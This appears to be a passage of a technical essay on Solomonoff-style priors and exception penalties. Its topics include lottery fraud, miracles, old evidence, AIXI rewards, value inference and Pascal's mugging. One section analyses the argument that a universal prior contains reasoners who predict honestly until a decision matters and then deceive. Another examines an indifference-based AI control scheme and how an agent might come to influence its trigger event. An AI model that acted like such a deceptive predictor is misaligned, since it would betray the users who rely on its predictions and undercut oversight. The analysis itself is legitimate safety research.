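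If flip 101 does land tails, the two-headed coin is ruled out, and the special run has a total of 26 bits. A coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time is close behind at about 33 bits, of which 25 are for the instruction and the number 99 and about 8 are the surprisal of the 101 flips. A few dozen more flips will decide between them, because the special run predicts about as many tails as heads from then on, while the biased coin predicts hardly any tails.

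### The lottery president's wife

Gurevich and Passmore's main example is an imaginary lottery in the state of Georgia. About 4 million people hold more than 10 million tickets. The winner is Donna, who bought three tickets and is married to John, the lottery's president. John responds to accusations of fraud by saying that someone had to win, and that a stranger with three tickets would have had the same small chance.

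A traditional answer appeals to Cournot's principle, named after the mathematician Antoine Cournot, that an event of very small probability will not happen. Gurevich and Passmore point out that the principle assumes a single trial and an event specified in advance. Without these conditions it is false, since every lottery has a winner whose chance was tiny. Their "bridge principle" relaxes the second condition by letting someone specify the event after the trial, as long as the specification is independent of the result. A very short description can count as independent because someone could naturally have written it beforehand.

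The length of a description is the number of symbols in its shortest formula in a small logical language. The language has a name for John and two properties, "close relative of John" and "close friend of John". The event being tested, that the winner is a close relative or friend of John, has a short formula, while no formula in the language can single out a stranger. Kolmogorov complexity is unsuitable here because no program can compute it, and because a universal machine has no information about John's family, so it would probably not give Donna a shorter description than a stranger. A version conditional on the background story might work, but the small language is simpler.

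The conditional version gives a clear answer once we put in numbers. Donna's chance of winning was about 3 in 10 million, a surprisal of 21.7 bits. Naming an arbitrary participant out of 4,000,000 takes 21.9 bits, so a clause that makes a particular stranger win gains nothing. Suppose that "someone close to the president wins" takes 8 bits and that John has 20 close relatives and friends. Picking out Donna then takes 8 + log₂ 20 = 12.3 bits, so the gain is 21.7 − 12.3 = 9.4 bits, or odds of roughly 650 to one for an exception over chance. John is right that Donna's win and the stranger's had the same surprisal, but an exception for Donna takes far fewer bits to specify.

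The result depends on how many draws we would have examined. If Georgia has held 1,000 draws and we would have noticed a scandal in any of them, the clause also has to specify the draw, which takes 10 bits and cancels the whole gain. A direct calculation supports this: if all 20 people buy three tickets for every draw, the chance that at least one of them wins in 1,000 draws is about 0.6 per cent, or 7.4 bits, slightly less than the 8 bits for the clause.

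Quisani complains about the "annoying freedom" in choosing the language, the relevant background and the event to test. For example, one of the apparent strangers might be John's secret lover. Someone could also add vocabulary until the actual winner has a short description. Gurevich and Passmore recommend the most frugal natural language, ideally written by someone who doesn't know who won. They expect experience and standard practice, rather than theory, to reduce this freedom. They add that Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem because the constant in the invariance theorem is unspecified.

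Gurevich and Passmore's method can only reject the claim that the draw was fair. To conclude that John cheated, a Bayesian also has to compare cheating with other explanations, such as a faulty machine. Gurevich and Passmore also consider background facts relevant, such as the fact that some lottery organisers have cheated.

### Simplicity theory

The cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles has built a theory of human surprise on a similar difference. In his simplicity theory, the unexpectedness of an event is

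U = generation complexity − description complexity.

Generation complexity is the number of bits needed to determine everything that, in the observer's understanding of the world, had to happen for the event to occur. Description complexity is the length of the shortest description the observer can find that singles out the event. Dessalles (2008), in *Simplicity Theory and Probability*, gives the example of six coins thrown on the floor that land in a straight line, equally spaced. Generating the positions takes 12 numbers, two for each coin. Describing them takes only four: two for the position of one coin, one for the direction of the line and one for the spacing. At 6 bits per number, U, which is generation complexity minus description complexity, is 48 bits.

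For a random process, the generation complexity of an observation is its surprisal under the base rule, so its unexpectedness, U, is close to the description gain. *Some Probability Judgments may Rely on Complexity Assessments* (Saillenfest and Dessalles, 2015) treats Levin's randomness deficiency as a special case of U.

Dessalles converts U into an "ex post probability", p = 2^−U, which he considers more adequate than Solomonoff's definition. He says Solomonoff considers only how hard an event is to generate. The website SimplicityTheory uses lottery draws to illustrate the disagreement. People regard 1-2-3-4-5-6 as far less probable than an irregular draw, and his theory also makes it less probable, by a factor of about eight million. Solomonoff's definition makes simple objects more probable, so Dessalles concludes that it gets lotteries wrong.

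The two formulas calculate different quantities, however. Suppose a lottery draws six numbers from 49, so each combination has a probability of 1 in 13,983,816, or about 2^−23.7. Suppose also that a clause making 1-2-3-4-5-6 come up takes 10 bits to specify the numbers and 12 bits to specify the date of the draw. Before the draw, the fair-lottery programs give this combination the same probability as any other, and the clause adds 2^−22 relative to the base rule, making 1-2-3-4-5-6 about four times as probable as an irregular combination. If 1-2-3-4-5-6 is then drawn, the clause is favoured over chance by 1.7 bits, or about three to one. The combination's short description therefore makes it more probable before the draw and makes its appearance evidence against chance.

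Dessalles's p makes more sense as the probability that chance produced what we have just seen. Two later papers by Sileno and Dessalles move toward this interpretation. In *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023), they propose that unexpectedness generalises Bayes' rule, but concede that its theoretical basis is largely unexplored. In another paper on the same connection, they equate 2^−U with the posterior probability of the observer's model given the observation. Similarly, if the exception is the only alternative to chance and the gain is large, 2^−gain is close to the posterior probability of chance.

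The theory still differs technically in that its descriptions are not self-delimiting, as Dessalles (2008) explains on its home page. He accepts that his probabilities add up to more than 1. For example, two unremarkable lottery draws can both have an ex post probability close to 1. The false-alarm bound relied on Kraft's inequality, which such codes don't satisfy. For every k, an endless series of fair flips contains infinitely many runs of heads that start at some flip t and last at least log t + k flips. If naming flip t took only log t bits, each of these runs would have a gain of about k bits, and an observer would see false alarms of every size. The extra bits that mark the end of a self-delimiting description prevent this.

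The human evidence is suggestive but limited. Saillenfest and Dessalles told 352 people about a writer who accuses another of copying a passage, and asked them to choose between two versions of each of six details. The theory predicts that plagiarism seems more likely when the passage is long, when it appears in one piece, when both books are short and when the page numbers are low. The choices showed a significant effect in the predicted direction for every detail except the page number in the accuser's own book (p ≈ 0.11). Based on answers from additional people, Saillenfest and Dessalles suggest post hoc that some participants thought nobody would steal from a place as conspicuous as the first few pages.

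They argue that probability theory predicts no effect of page numbers. This is true if every page is equally likely, but a Bayesian who gives more weight to short descriptions would expect page 5 to matter more than page 122. So the experiment is evidence against a uniform prior, but it doesn't show whether people calculate complexities instead of probabilities.

Betting is a better test because the two approaches disagree about it. In a weekly lottery with 1,000 numbers, people avoided recent winners. Saillenfest and Dessalles explain that a number from four weeks ago takes only about 2 bits to describe instead of 10, so its return would be very unexpected. But people would feel that surprise only after the draw. Before a fair draw, the old number has the same chance as any other, and a universal prior gives it a slightly higher probability because a program that repeats old numbers is short.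 Avoiding the number is therefore a mistake, even if the theory describes the bettors' behavior correctly.

### Testimony for a miracle

David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event it reports. For Hume, a miracle violates a law of nature that uniform experience supports. In this report's terms, the law is the base rule and the miracle is an exception. Hume's maxim then means that the testimony must favour the miracle by more bits than the exception adds to the program's length.

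Suppose the exception costs 30 bits, about as many as it takes to name one day in Laplace's record of sunrises. Each witness is ten times as likely to report the miracle if it happened as if it didn't, and the witnesses are independent. Each report is then worth log 10, or 3.32 bits. Nine witnesses contribute 29.9 bits, which is just short of even odds. With ten, the miracle is favoured by about nine to one. (These figures and the ones that follow are invented.)

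The philosopher John Earman used Bayesian reasoning against Hume's argument on miracles in his book *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Enough independent witnesses can overcome any prior above zero, as Charles Babbage had shown in the 1830s. The number needed grows only in proportion to the length of the exception in bits, so an exception of 300 bits needs 91 witnesses if each report favors it by 10 to 1. Past experience can't rule out a miracle in principle unless it justifies a prior of exactly zero, and a universal prior gives a probability above zero to every exception that a program can express. Earman also objects that Hume's maxim, read in Bayesian terms, means only that testimony is sufficient when it is sufficient.

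Another reply goes back to Hume's contemporary Richard Price. We believe a newspaper that prints the winning number in a lottery, even though that ticket was very unlikely to win. Suppose there are 10 million tickets and the newspaper is wrong one time in a hundred. A mistaken report could contain any of the other numbers, so the chance that it would contain this one is also tiny. The two improbabilities cancel, and the odds that the report is correct are 99 to one. Price's example refutes the idea that testimony can never establish a very improbable event. But the improbabilities cancel only because there are millions of equally likely mistakes. People who invent a miracle don't choose at random from millions of possible stories, so a lie is much more likely to produce a particular miracle report than a mistake is to produce a particular lottery number.

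The calculation with ten witnesses assumes that they err independently. We can also consider the hypothesis that they colluded, which has a 12-bit penalty and which we assume predicts their reports exactly as well as the miracle does.

| Witnesses | Miracle over independent error | Collusion over independent error | Collusion over miracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −16.7 bits | +1.3 bits | 18 bits |
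| 10 | +3.2 bits | +21.2 bits | 18 bits |
| 100 | +302 bits | +320 bits | 18 bits |

Ten witnesses are enough to refute independent error, but every new witness supports collusion and the miracle equally. Collusion therefore stays 18 bits ahead however many people testify, which leaves the miracle with a probability of about 1 in 260,000.

Only evidence that the two hypotheses predict differently can close the gap. Six independent findings that are each ten times as likely under the miracle as under collusion would be enough, such as proof that certain witnesses had never met. More witnesses also help if a conspiracy becomes harder to keep secret as it grows. If each conspirator has a 10 per cent chance of confessing and none does, each witness lowers the log-odds of collusion by 0.15 bits, and collusion loses its lead at 119 witnesses.

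Earman is right that testimony can overcome any finite improbability. Hume's doubts about the witnesses are stronger. He argued that people enjoy tales of wonders and that many reported miracles had turned out to be forgeries, which are reasons to think that a shared error or deception takes few bits to state.

Evidence for a miracle still counts even if we reject the miracle. Scott Alexander makes this point on his blog Astral Codex Ten about Fátima, Portugal, where a crowd reported in 1917 that the sun had moved strangely. If nobody can explain the reports, he says, they should raise our confidence in Catholicism somewhat, even if we still conclude that a natural explanation probably exists. Using that conclusion to argue that the reports were never surprising would be double counting. In the example above, the testimony of ten witnesses shifts the odds by 33 bits toward the miracle over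 independent error. The miracle remains improbable because the testimony favors collusion over independent error by just as much.

### Theories built to fit known data

Scientists often know the evidence before they have the theory. Astronomers had measured an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity accounted for it. This creates the problem of old evidence for Bayesians. They must decide what prior to give a theory that nobody had thought of when the data were collected, and whether known data can still support it, given that someone may have designed the theory to fit them.

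Hutter argues that the prior of a theory H is 2^−K(H), regardless of what anyone knew and when. The universal mixture contained the theory all along, so it doesn't have to be added later. He claims that this prior automatically penalises theories fitted to the evidence, because building the evidence E into H makes K(H) at least about K(E), while a theory made from scratch can be short.

Any theory from which a short program can calculate E satisfies the inequality, because the theory and that program together describe E. The inequality therefore doesn't by itself distinguish theories fitted to the data from those that weren't. The prior penalises length. Every theory that exactly reproduces irregular data is long, but a theory that captures a simple pattern in the data can be short, even if its author looked at the data while devising it.

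The false-alarm bound supports Hutter's claim. Suppose someone tries every exception that takes up to 20 bits to describe and keeps the one that fits best. With so many candidates, one may well match a 20-bit surprise by luck, but its gain is zero after subtracting the 20 bits needed to describe it. The bound covers all exceptions together, so we don't need to know how many were tried.

Newton's theory left 43 seconds of arc per century of the drift in Mercury's orbit unexplained. Adding this drift to the theory as an exception takes 27 bits: 3 to pick one of eight planets, 14 for the number 43 and 10 for instructions. The patch improves the fit to the data by far more than 27 bits if the measurements are precise. If general relativity is 60 bits longer than Newton's theory, the patched theory is still 33 bits ahead after Mercury. But if Newton's theory needs patches of the same size for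 two other anomalies that general relativity explains, the three patches total 81 bits and general relativity is ahead by 21. The comparison is the same whether the measurements came before or after the theory.

This protection fails if someone who knows E chooses a reference machine with E built in, or puts E into the background knowledge and then counts it again as data to explain. An exception that copies E would then add almost nothing to the program's length but still raise the hypothesis's log-likelihood by the full surprisal of E. To avoid this, we have to choose the machine and the background knowledge before counting E, or leave E out of both.

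A theory can also seem to explain many facts without saving any bits. Alexander's example is the theory that aliens helped Napoleon, which accounts for his victory at Austerlitz, his escape from Elba and dozens of other surprises. But "aliens arranged whatever happened" doesn't predict which battles he would win unless the theory includes a clause for each event. Without those clauses, the events have the same surprisal as before.

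Such explanations become more reasonable when we already know that the cause exists. Alexander notes that we can blame a burglar for missing valuables because we know there are burglars, and that a particular miracle would be more plausible if we knew that gods performed them. This is because a second exception can reuse parts of the first. Suppose that 20 of the 30 bits for our miracle describe what kind of thing happened and how, and the other 10 specify when and where. Once those 20 bits are in the program, another miracle of the same kind adds only 10 more, so four independent witnesses are enough instead of ten.

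Two miracles can therefore support each other. If each had seven independent witnesses, neither alone would overcome its 30-bit penalty, because seven reports provide only 23 bits of evidence. Together the miracles have a penalty of 40 bits instead of 60, and the fourteen reports provide 46.5 bits. But hoaxes can share a description in the same way. If a second hoax can reuse 8 of the 12 bits that describe collusion, the two hoaxes have a combined penalty of 16 bits, and collusion's advantage over miracles grows from 18 bits to 24.

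## Hypotheses that mention a utility function

A utility function gives each outcome a number that says how much an agent values it. In most decisions, the length of this function has no effect on any probability. To evaluate an action a, the agent calculates

expected utility of a = Σ w(H) · P(o|H, a) · u(o), summed over all hypotheses H and outcomes o.

Here w(H) is the weight of H after the data so far, and P(o|H, a) is the probability of outcome o under H if the agent takes action a. The utility u(o) multiplies these probabilities but does not change them. An agent can therefore value sunrises on every day except day 1,826,214 without believing anything improbable.

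The length of a utility function matters when a hypothesis has to contain the function or specify where to find it. This happens when the environment provides the rewards, when events depend on what the agent values, and when someone tries to infer an agent's values from its behaviour.

### Rewards that come from the environment

AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, has no utility function of its own. At each step it sends the environment an action and receives an observation and a reward. The environment is a program that produces both. If W is the part that generates the observations and R is the reward rule, the chain rule gives the pair a prior weight of

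w(W with R) = 2^−(K(W) + K(R|W)), up to a constant factor.

A reward rule with an exception therefore has a lower weight than the plain rule, just as a record of sunrises with an exception has a lower weight than a record without one.

Suppose an agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0, except on press 5,000, when the rewards are swapped. The number 5,000 takes 23 bits in the code that puts the length first. The instructions for the exception take another 7 bits, so the exception adds 30 bits to the program, and the prior odds favor the plain rule by about a billion to one. After 4,999 presses, the plain rule and the rule with the exception have predicted the same rewards, so the odds haven't changed, and the agent presses left again.

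By contrast, an agent whose own utility function contains this exception will press right on press 5,000. Stating the exception still takes 30 bits, but those bits don't lower the prior of any hypothesis, because the agent isn't guessing what it values.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use the same weights to measure intelligence. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ,

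where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Complete failure in one environment lowers the score by at most that environment's weight. If the program for the buttons without the exception takes 20 bits, failing there costs up to 2^−20, while failing in the version with the exception costs at most 2^−50.

An exception can be short and still affect a great deal of reward. Suppose a 30-bit clause ends all rewards for good if the agent presses left on press 5,000. If the agent expects to earn 1 on each of m later presses, the clause lowers the expected reward for pressing left by about m · 2^−30. This outweighs the immediate reward of 1 once m exceeds about a billion. But a clause with the same penalty for pressing right is about equally long, so the two nearly cancel. If one clause were one bit longer than the other, m would have to exceed two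 billion. The priors that Leike and Hutter built to trap AIXI remove this balance by giving one clause nearly all of the weight and the opposite clause almost none.

### Worlds that respond to what an agent values

People sometimes suspect that things go wrong exactly when it matters to them. As a hypothesis, this is a base rule H with a clause that checks how much is at stake for a particular agent and changes the outcome if the stakes are high. The check needs the agent's utility function u, so the prior weight is at least

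w(H with the clause) ≥ 2^−(K(H) + K(u|H) + c),

where c is the number of bits for the remaining instructions, such as what counts as high stakes and what goes wrong.

K(u|H) can be far smaller than K(u). If H generates a world that contains the agent, the agent's values are already somewhere in that world, and the clause can look them up:

K(u|H) ≤ bits to locate u + bits to read it + a constant.

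As in the example of the prophecy, the hypothesis can use a short pointer, here to the agent itself instead of to a text. Suppose a machine keeps in a file a utility function that would take a million bits to write out. Picking one machine out of 8.6 billion takes 33 bits, and picking one file out of a million takes 20. Suppose also that reading the file and applying it takes another 50, including the instructions counted in c. The clause is then 103 bits long instead of more than a million.

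The clause can be even shorter. H has to produce this machine's observations, so it must already specify which machine in the world they come from. The clause can reuse that location, which saves the 33 bits and leaves 70. A clause about the machine whose observations H predicts is therefore shorter than the same clause about another machine.

So having complicated values gives an agent little protection against this sort of hypothesis, but 70 bits is still a large penalty. Reaching even odds takes evidence that is about 10^21 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If important plans normally fail one time in ten, but always fail under the hypothesis, each failure provides 3.3 bits of evidence, and 22 failures in a row bring the hypothesis past even odds. A single success refutes this strict hypothesis. A version in which failures start only at some future date is still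 possible after a success, but specifying the date takes extra bits.

Such a run also has shorter explanations. Important tasks may be harder, and the agent may fail at everything above a certain difficulty. If this explanation takes 25 bits and the important tasks were all hard, it predicts the failures equally well and stays 45 bits ahead however long the run continues. To distinguish the two explanations, the agent would have to try some easy tasks with high stakes, or some hard ones with nothing at stake.

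Reading the utility function is difficult when the agent is a person. People's values aren't stored explicitly, so the clause needs a routine that finds an agent in a mass of particles and works out what it wants. The same question arises about how complex the hypothesis that a benevolent being governs the world is, since it needs a routine that recognises what is good. A universal prior counts the length of the routine but not its running time, so the hypothesis is no simpler if an omniscient being would find the task easy. Nobody has written such a routine. Some people assume that a short routine for detecting agents exists, while others see no credible way to write one even with unlimited computing time.

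### Reasoners who make the exceptions themselves

An agent's values can also affect what a program predicts without any clause that refers to them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that many programs in a universal prior contain reasoners with preferences of their own. These reasoners could predict someone's data correctly until a prediction matters, and then give whichever prediction suits them. The argument has five premises:

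1. A short program can generate a whole world with simple laws. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule.
2. Some of these worlds produce reasoners with preferences, for instance by evolution.
3. A program can turn a world into a sequence of symbols by reading one part of it, such as a particular cell at regular intervals. The reasoners can work out which parts the shortest programs read, and take control of them.
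4. People in other worlds use a universal prior for important decisions, which gives the reasoners a motive to influence it.
5. The reasoners' world, together with the instruction for reading it, is short enough to compete with the other programs that fit the same data.

The shortest program for predicting what a person types next might simulate the person, the Earth, our whole universe, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* compares this indirect approach to programming in a version of Python where you have to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in that language is to call the built-in command that runs ordinary Python and put the real program inside.

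The exception penalty normally favors honest predictors, because a program that gets the first N symbols right and then switches to something else must be longer if it specifies the switch. A program that simulates a world containing reasoners can avoid this penalty. It specifies only the world's laws, its starting state and an instruction to read a cell. The reasoners decide to be accurate at first and to exert influence later, and their decision follows from the laws, so it adds no bits to the program.

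This reply is correct as far as it goes. To remove the exception here, we would have to add a clause that stops the reasoners from acting, so the honest version of their world is the longer program. But this says nothing about how their world compares with an unrelated program that predicts the data directly. That comparison is

log odds of the detour over the direct program = L(direct) − [L(world) + L(reading) + s],

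where each L is a length in bits and s is the surprisal of the data so far under what the reasoners choose to send. The reasoners can't know which of countless possible users they are predicting for, so they have to divide their efforts, and s measures what this costs them.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates how many bytes it takes to specify the world and the reading instruction. Programmers have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit into an eight-by-eight square, which adds 8 bytes, and the reading instruction might take 2. With the shortest program, the total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and the essay gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, it estimates that the user has fed the prior at least a million bytes of data by the time of an important decision.

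The 6-byte program works only if that language is the reference machine. With the 96-byte program, the description of the world is 720 bits longer. The starting pattern is also a guess, since nobody has found a small one that produces intelligent life. The million bytes don't by themselves favour the reasoners, because the direct program has to reproduce them too. A program that simulates our universe and picks out one keyboard also gets most of those bytes from the universe's laws and the keyboard's location, so only the difference in length between the two routes matters.

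The dispute is therefore mostly about s. The reasoners don't care about being right everywhere. If they concentrate on users whose reference machine gives their world a short program, perhaps one in a million or one in a billion, they can give each of these users 20 to 30 bits more weight. If they also concentrate on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand, they gain another 10 bits. A direct program that just points to a keyboard doesn't use the fact that anything depends on it, so it appears to waste these 30 to 40 bits.

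Critics answer that a direct program can make the same selection without including the civilisation, by restricting itself to sequences on which somebody's important decision depends. The question is then whether this restriction takes fewer bits to write down than a whole world whose inhabitants arrive at it by themselves. Reasoners in a world like ours could narrow the choice further by using what they know about such worlds, but specifying that they live in one takes extra bits. If the reasoners have 2^N equally attractive situations to simulate, picking out ours takes them N bits, and a direct program may need about the same number. Nobody knows how to calculate any of these figures, and a few dozen bits either way would reverse the result.

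Some other objections do not depend on the count. In the Game of Life, the simplest instruction reads a cell from the first moment, long before anyone exists to control it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replies that direct programs also have to start reading at a particular time, and that large numbers can have short descriptions. Predicting other worlds would use computing power that the reasoners might prefer to use for something else, although they could share the computation among many worlds. Reasoners with opposite preferences might also cancel each other out. But if a hundred equally influential civilisations want different things from the same decision, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent. For each, this adds log 100, or 6.6 bits, which is little compared with the other lengths.

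A more serious difficulty is that the reasoners can't compute the universal prior they want to influence. They have to approximate it, and it contains other reasoners who are approximating it too. Small errors might stay small at every level, as they do in chess programs that play well with a very crude model of the opponent, or they might change the outcome completely. Nobody has built a formal model we could use to find out which.

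The bound on prediction errors partly limits the damage. If a 1,000-bit program generates the true data, the predictor can give the correct symbol a probability below one half on fewer than 1,400 occasions, and each time the reasoners send a wrong symbol, the predictor eliminates their program. But someone might face only ten important decisions, and the bound allows an error in all ten.

A related argument doesn't depend on program length. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, an oracle with great predictive power advises humans on a war against aliens. It suspects it may be in a simulation and considers who would build one. Human values seem unusual and the aliens' values more common, so it expects the builders to reward advice that helps the aliens. Any predictor that gives enough probability to being in such a simulation faces this problem, whatever prior it started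 from. *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* retells Christiano's version as a story about what we would see if we lived in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

The argument refutes one defence, that a predictor which turns bad must be a longer program than one which doesn't. Whether the reasoners get a noticeable share of the weight depends on premise 5, and the estimates for it are too rough to support either answer.

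### Inferring values from behaviour

A utility function can also be the thing we want to find out. Suppose we have watched someone for years and know what she does in every situation. Call this behaviour π. To explain it, we look for a utility function u and a planner p, which is a program that takes a utility function and returns behaviour. The pair fits if p applied to u gives π, and its prior weight is

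w(p, u) = 2^−K(p, u).

We need the planner because people make mistakes. If a person always chose the best option, her choices would reveal what she wants, but real people are sometimes forgetful, impatient or confused. We hope that the shortest pair of planner and utility function that fits a person's behaviour will separate her wishes from her mistakes.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a prior favoring simple hypotheses isn't enough to infer what an irrational agent wants from its behavior. For example, a woman who chooses tea over coffee every morning may want tea and choose well, want coffee and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and follow a fixed habit. Each hypothesis pairs a utility function with a way of choosing, and all three predict tea every morning. Under Bayes' rule, observing more mornings therefore doesn't change the odds between them.

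The prior doesn't help much either. Anyone who has p and u can run one on the other and get π, so for every pair that fits,

K(p, u) ≥ K(π) − c.

One possible pair has a u that is zero everywhere and a planner that ignores u and carries out π. Its length is at most K(π) + c′, so no pair can be more than c + c′ bits shorter, even though we learn nothing from this pair about what she wants. The same holds for a utility function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that always picks the action with the highest utility. Reversing the sign of u and making the planner minimize it also adds only a few bits, so every sensible account of a person has an opposite of nearly the same length.

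The same difficulty arises with a single exception. Suppose she has coffee instead of tea on day 400. We can add a clause to her utility function so that she wanted coffee that day, or to the planner so that she wanted tea but took the wrong cup. Either clause has to specify day 400, which takes 19 bits, and the choice of coffee. The exception adds about the same length in both places, so we can't use length to determine whether she wanted coffee or made a mistake.

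This matters only if we want to do more than predict her. To act on her behalf, we need to know what she would choose if she were better informed or made no mistakes, and the pairs imply different answers.

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that their argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. We divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and there too we can write down degenerate pairs, such as a law that lists everything that happens and initial conditions that do nothing. Yet physicists look for simple laws and seem to find the right ones. Another part of the reply is that even small differences in length matter. If we add an unobtrusive twist to a theory T, the resulting theory T* is slightly longer, so a search for the shortest theory will return T. If a difference of a few bits didn't count, Occam's razor would fail everywhere.

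This reply succeeds if the shortest program for her behaviour works by storing her wishes and planning from them. The degenerate planner that carries out π then contains the true pair plus a wrapper that hides it, so the true pair is shorter by the length of the wrapper. But if the shortest program for π is a collection of habits and reflexes with no separate part that holds her wishes, any pair that specifies her wishes has to add them, and the degenerate pair is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the second case for human beings. Their critics consider the arguments for this weak. Defenders say it would be astonishing if people had a reward in their heads that drives everything they do, whereas physics may well follow a simple law that stays the same for every starting state.

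Even in the favourable case, the advantage is only the length of a wrapper or a pair of minus signs. That might be 10 bits, which corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one, and a different reference machine could cancel it. Physics has the same weakness in principle, but a physicist who picks a degenerate pair still predicts the same observations. Someone who gets the sign of a person's wishes wrong will also predict her behaviour perfectly, but will do the opposite of what she wants when trying to help her.

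### A utility function that depends on a rare event

When designers write the utility function themselves, they can use it to make an agent act on something that it considers almost impossible. One proposal for controlling AI systems does it as follows. Choose a rare event E that the agent can't influence. The agent's utility is a constant C if E doesn't happen, and an ordinary function u if it does. The agent then maximises

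P(not E) · C + P(E) · U(a),

where U(a) is the expected value of u if E happens and the agent takes action a. The first term and the factor P(E) are the same for every action, so the best action is simply the one with the highest U(a). The size of P(E) makes no difference as long as it is above zero, and neither does the value of C.

In the standard example, the designers send a 100-bit signal, ON, along a wire through a gas to switch on a second machine. No other signal will switch it on. E is the event that the gas molecules erase the signal and write a random one in its place. The agent knows that the signal will almost certainly get through. But if E happens, the random signal has only a 2^−100 chance of being ON, so the agent acts as though the second machine will stay off.

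Then ON arrives, as expected. The agent's choices now affect its utility only if the molecules erased ON and wrote ON again by chance, so it plans for that case. The agent never holds a false belief, but it has to reverse its earlier plans, as it knew it almost certainly would. It made those plans anyway because in nearly all the worlds where it reverses them, its utility is C whatever it does.

The proposal says nothing about the agent's prior, and takes for granted that in a world where E happens, it happens by coincidence. With a universal prior, this doesn't follow. E can come about by chance under ordinary physics, with a surprisal of s bits, or through an exception clause that makes it happen, at a cost of k bits. By the formula for the description gain, if E happens,

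odds of a special law over coincidence = 2^(s − k).

The agent plans for a coincidence if s is smaller than k, and for a world whose laws single out E if k is smaller. Which one it plans for matters here because its utility function excludes every other world from the calculation. In an ordinary decision this would hardly matter, because both kinds of world are so improbable.

Suppose an extremely improbable molecular event has a surprisal of 1,000 bits, and a clause that overwrites the signal on this wire at this moment with a random one takes 150 bits. A clause that writes back a copy of the original signal might take 10 bits more.

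| How the overwriting happened | Total bits before the signal arrives | Total bits after ON arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence, random signal | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Special law, random signal | 150 | 250 |
| Special law, copy of the original | 160 | 160 |

Before the signal arrives, the agent gives coincidence almost no weight. It plans for a special law, and the chance that this law will write ON is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2^100. The agent still acts as though the second machine will probably stay off, but it will take precautions in case the machine turns on if they take little enough effort. After ON arrives, the agent plans for a world in which something copies signals on this wire. That world may differ from ours in other ways. A law for every signal on the wire doesn't have to specify a moment, so it could be shorter than a law for this signal alone. In that case, the agent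 would expect the same interference with everything it sends later. If the law always writes back an exact copy, no observation will contradict it.

Giving E a longer description doesn't solve this. The designers could toss a coin 1,000 times, write the result into the utility function, and let E be the event that a second series of 1,000 tosses comes out the same. A clause that spelled out the series would need at least 1,000 bits. But the agent's utility function is part of the world and contains the series, so the clause can point to the series there instead of spelling it out, as in the hypothesis that things go wrong when they matter to the agent. If the pointer takes 70 bits, the special law is ahead of coincidence by 930 bits.

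Choosing a less rare event does work. Let E be 20 heads in a row from a fair coin at a stated time. Its surprisal is 20 bits, so if a clause that brings it about adds 70 bits to the program, coincidence is the more probable explanation by 50 bits. The designers lose nothing by choosing such an event, since the size of P(E) doesn't affect the agent's choices.

The smaller surprisal also helps with the assumption that the agent can't influence E. Under a universal prior, some programs contain a law by which E depends on what the agent does. If P(E) differs between actions, we have to write the agent's expected utility as

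C + P(E|a) · (U(a) − C),

and the value of C matters after all. When U(a) is above C, the agent has a reason to make E more likely. In the example with the gas, suppose that a law by which E happens only if the agent presses a certain button takes 170 bits. Pressing the button then raises P(E) by about one part in a million, because most of P(E) comes from the 150-bit law. With the coin, ordinary chance already gives E a probability of 2^−20, and the same 170-bit law would raise it by only one part in 2^150.

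## Very large utilities and very small priors

In the two-button example, a 30-bit exception mattered once a billion later rewards depended on it. An agent would have to press buttons for a very long time to collect that many. But a hypothesis can also specify directly how much utility is at stake, and a few bits are enough to specify a number far larger than a billion.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the best-known case in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he is refused. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any doubt about God, but every quantity in the mugging is finite. In most later versions, the stranger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people, the number used below.

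The computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced the arrow notation. One arrow stands for exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. A tower of only four threes is a number with 3.6 trillion digits, compared with 81 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10^80.

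The stranger's claim is ordinary physics with a special case, a clause that makes the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people depend on what happens to these five dollars. If the clause takes 1,000 bits, nearly all of them describe the outside powers, the stranger and the condition about the money. The number of people adds very little, because a short routine can compute it from two 3s and the number of arrows. In the code that puts the length first, "3 arrows" takes 8 bits and "4 arrows" takes 9. The extra bit halves the weight of the hypothesis and raises the stakes from 3↑↑↑3 lives to 3↑↑↑↑3.

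Yudkowsky grants that magic powers take many more bits to specify than the English phrase suggests. But 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that it stays practically unchanged when multiplied by a fraction written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. An agent that maximises expected utility and values every life equally therefore hands over the money.

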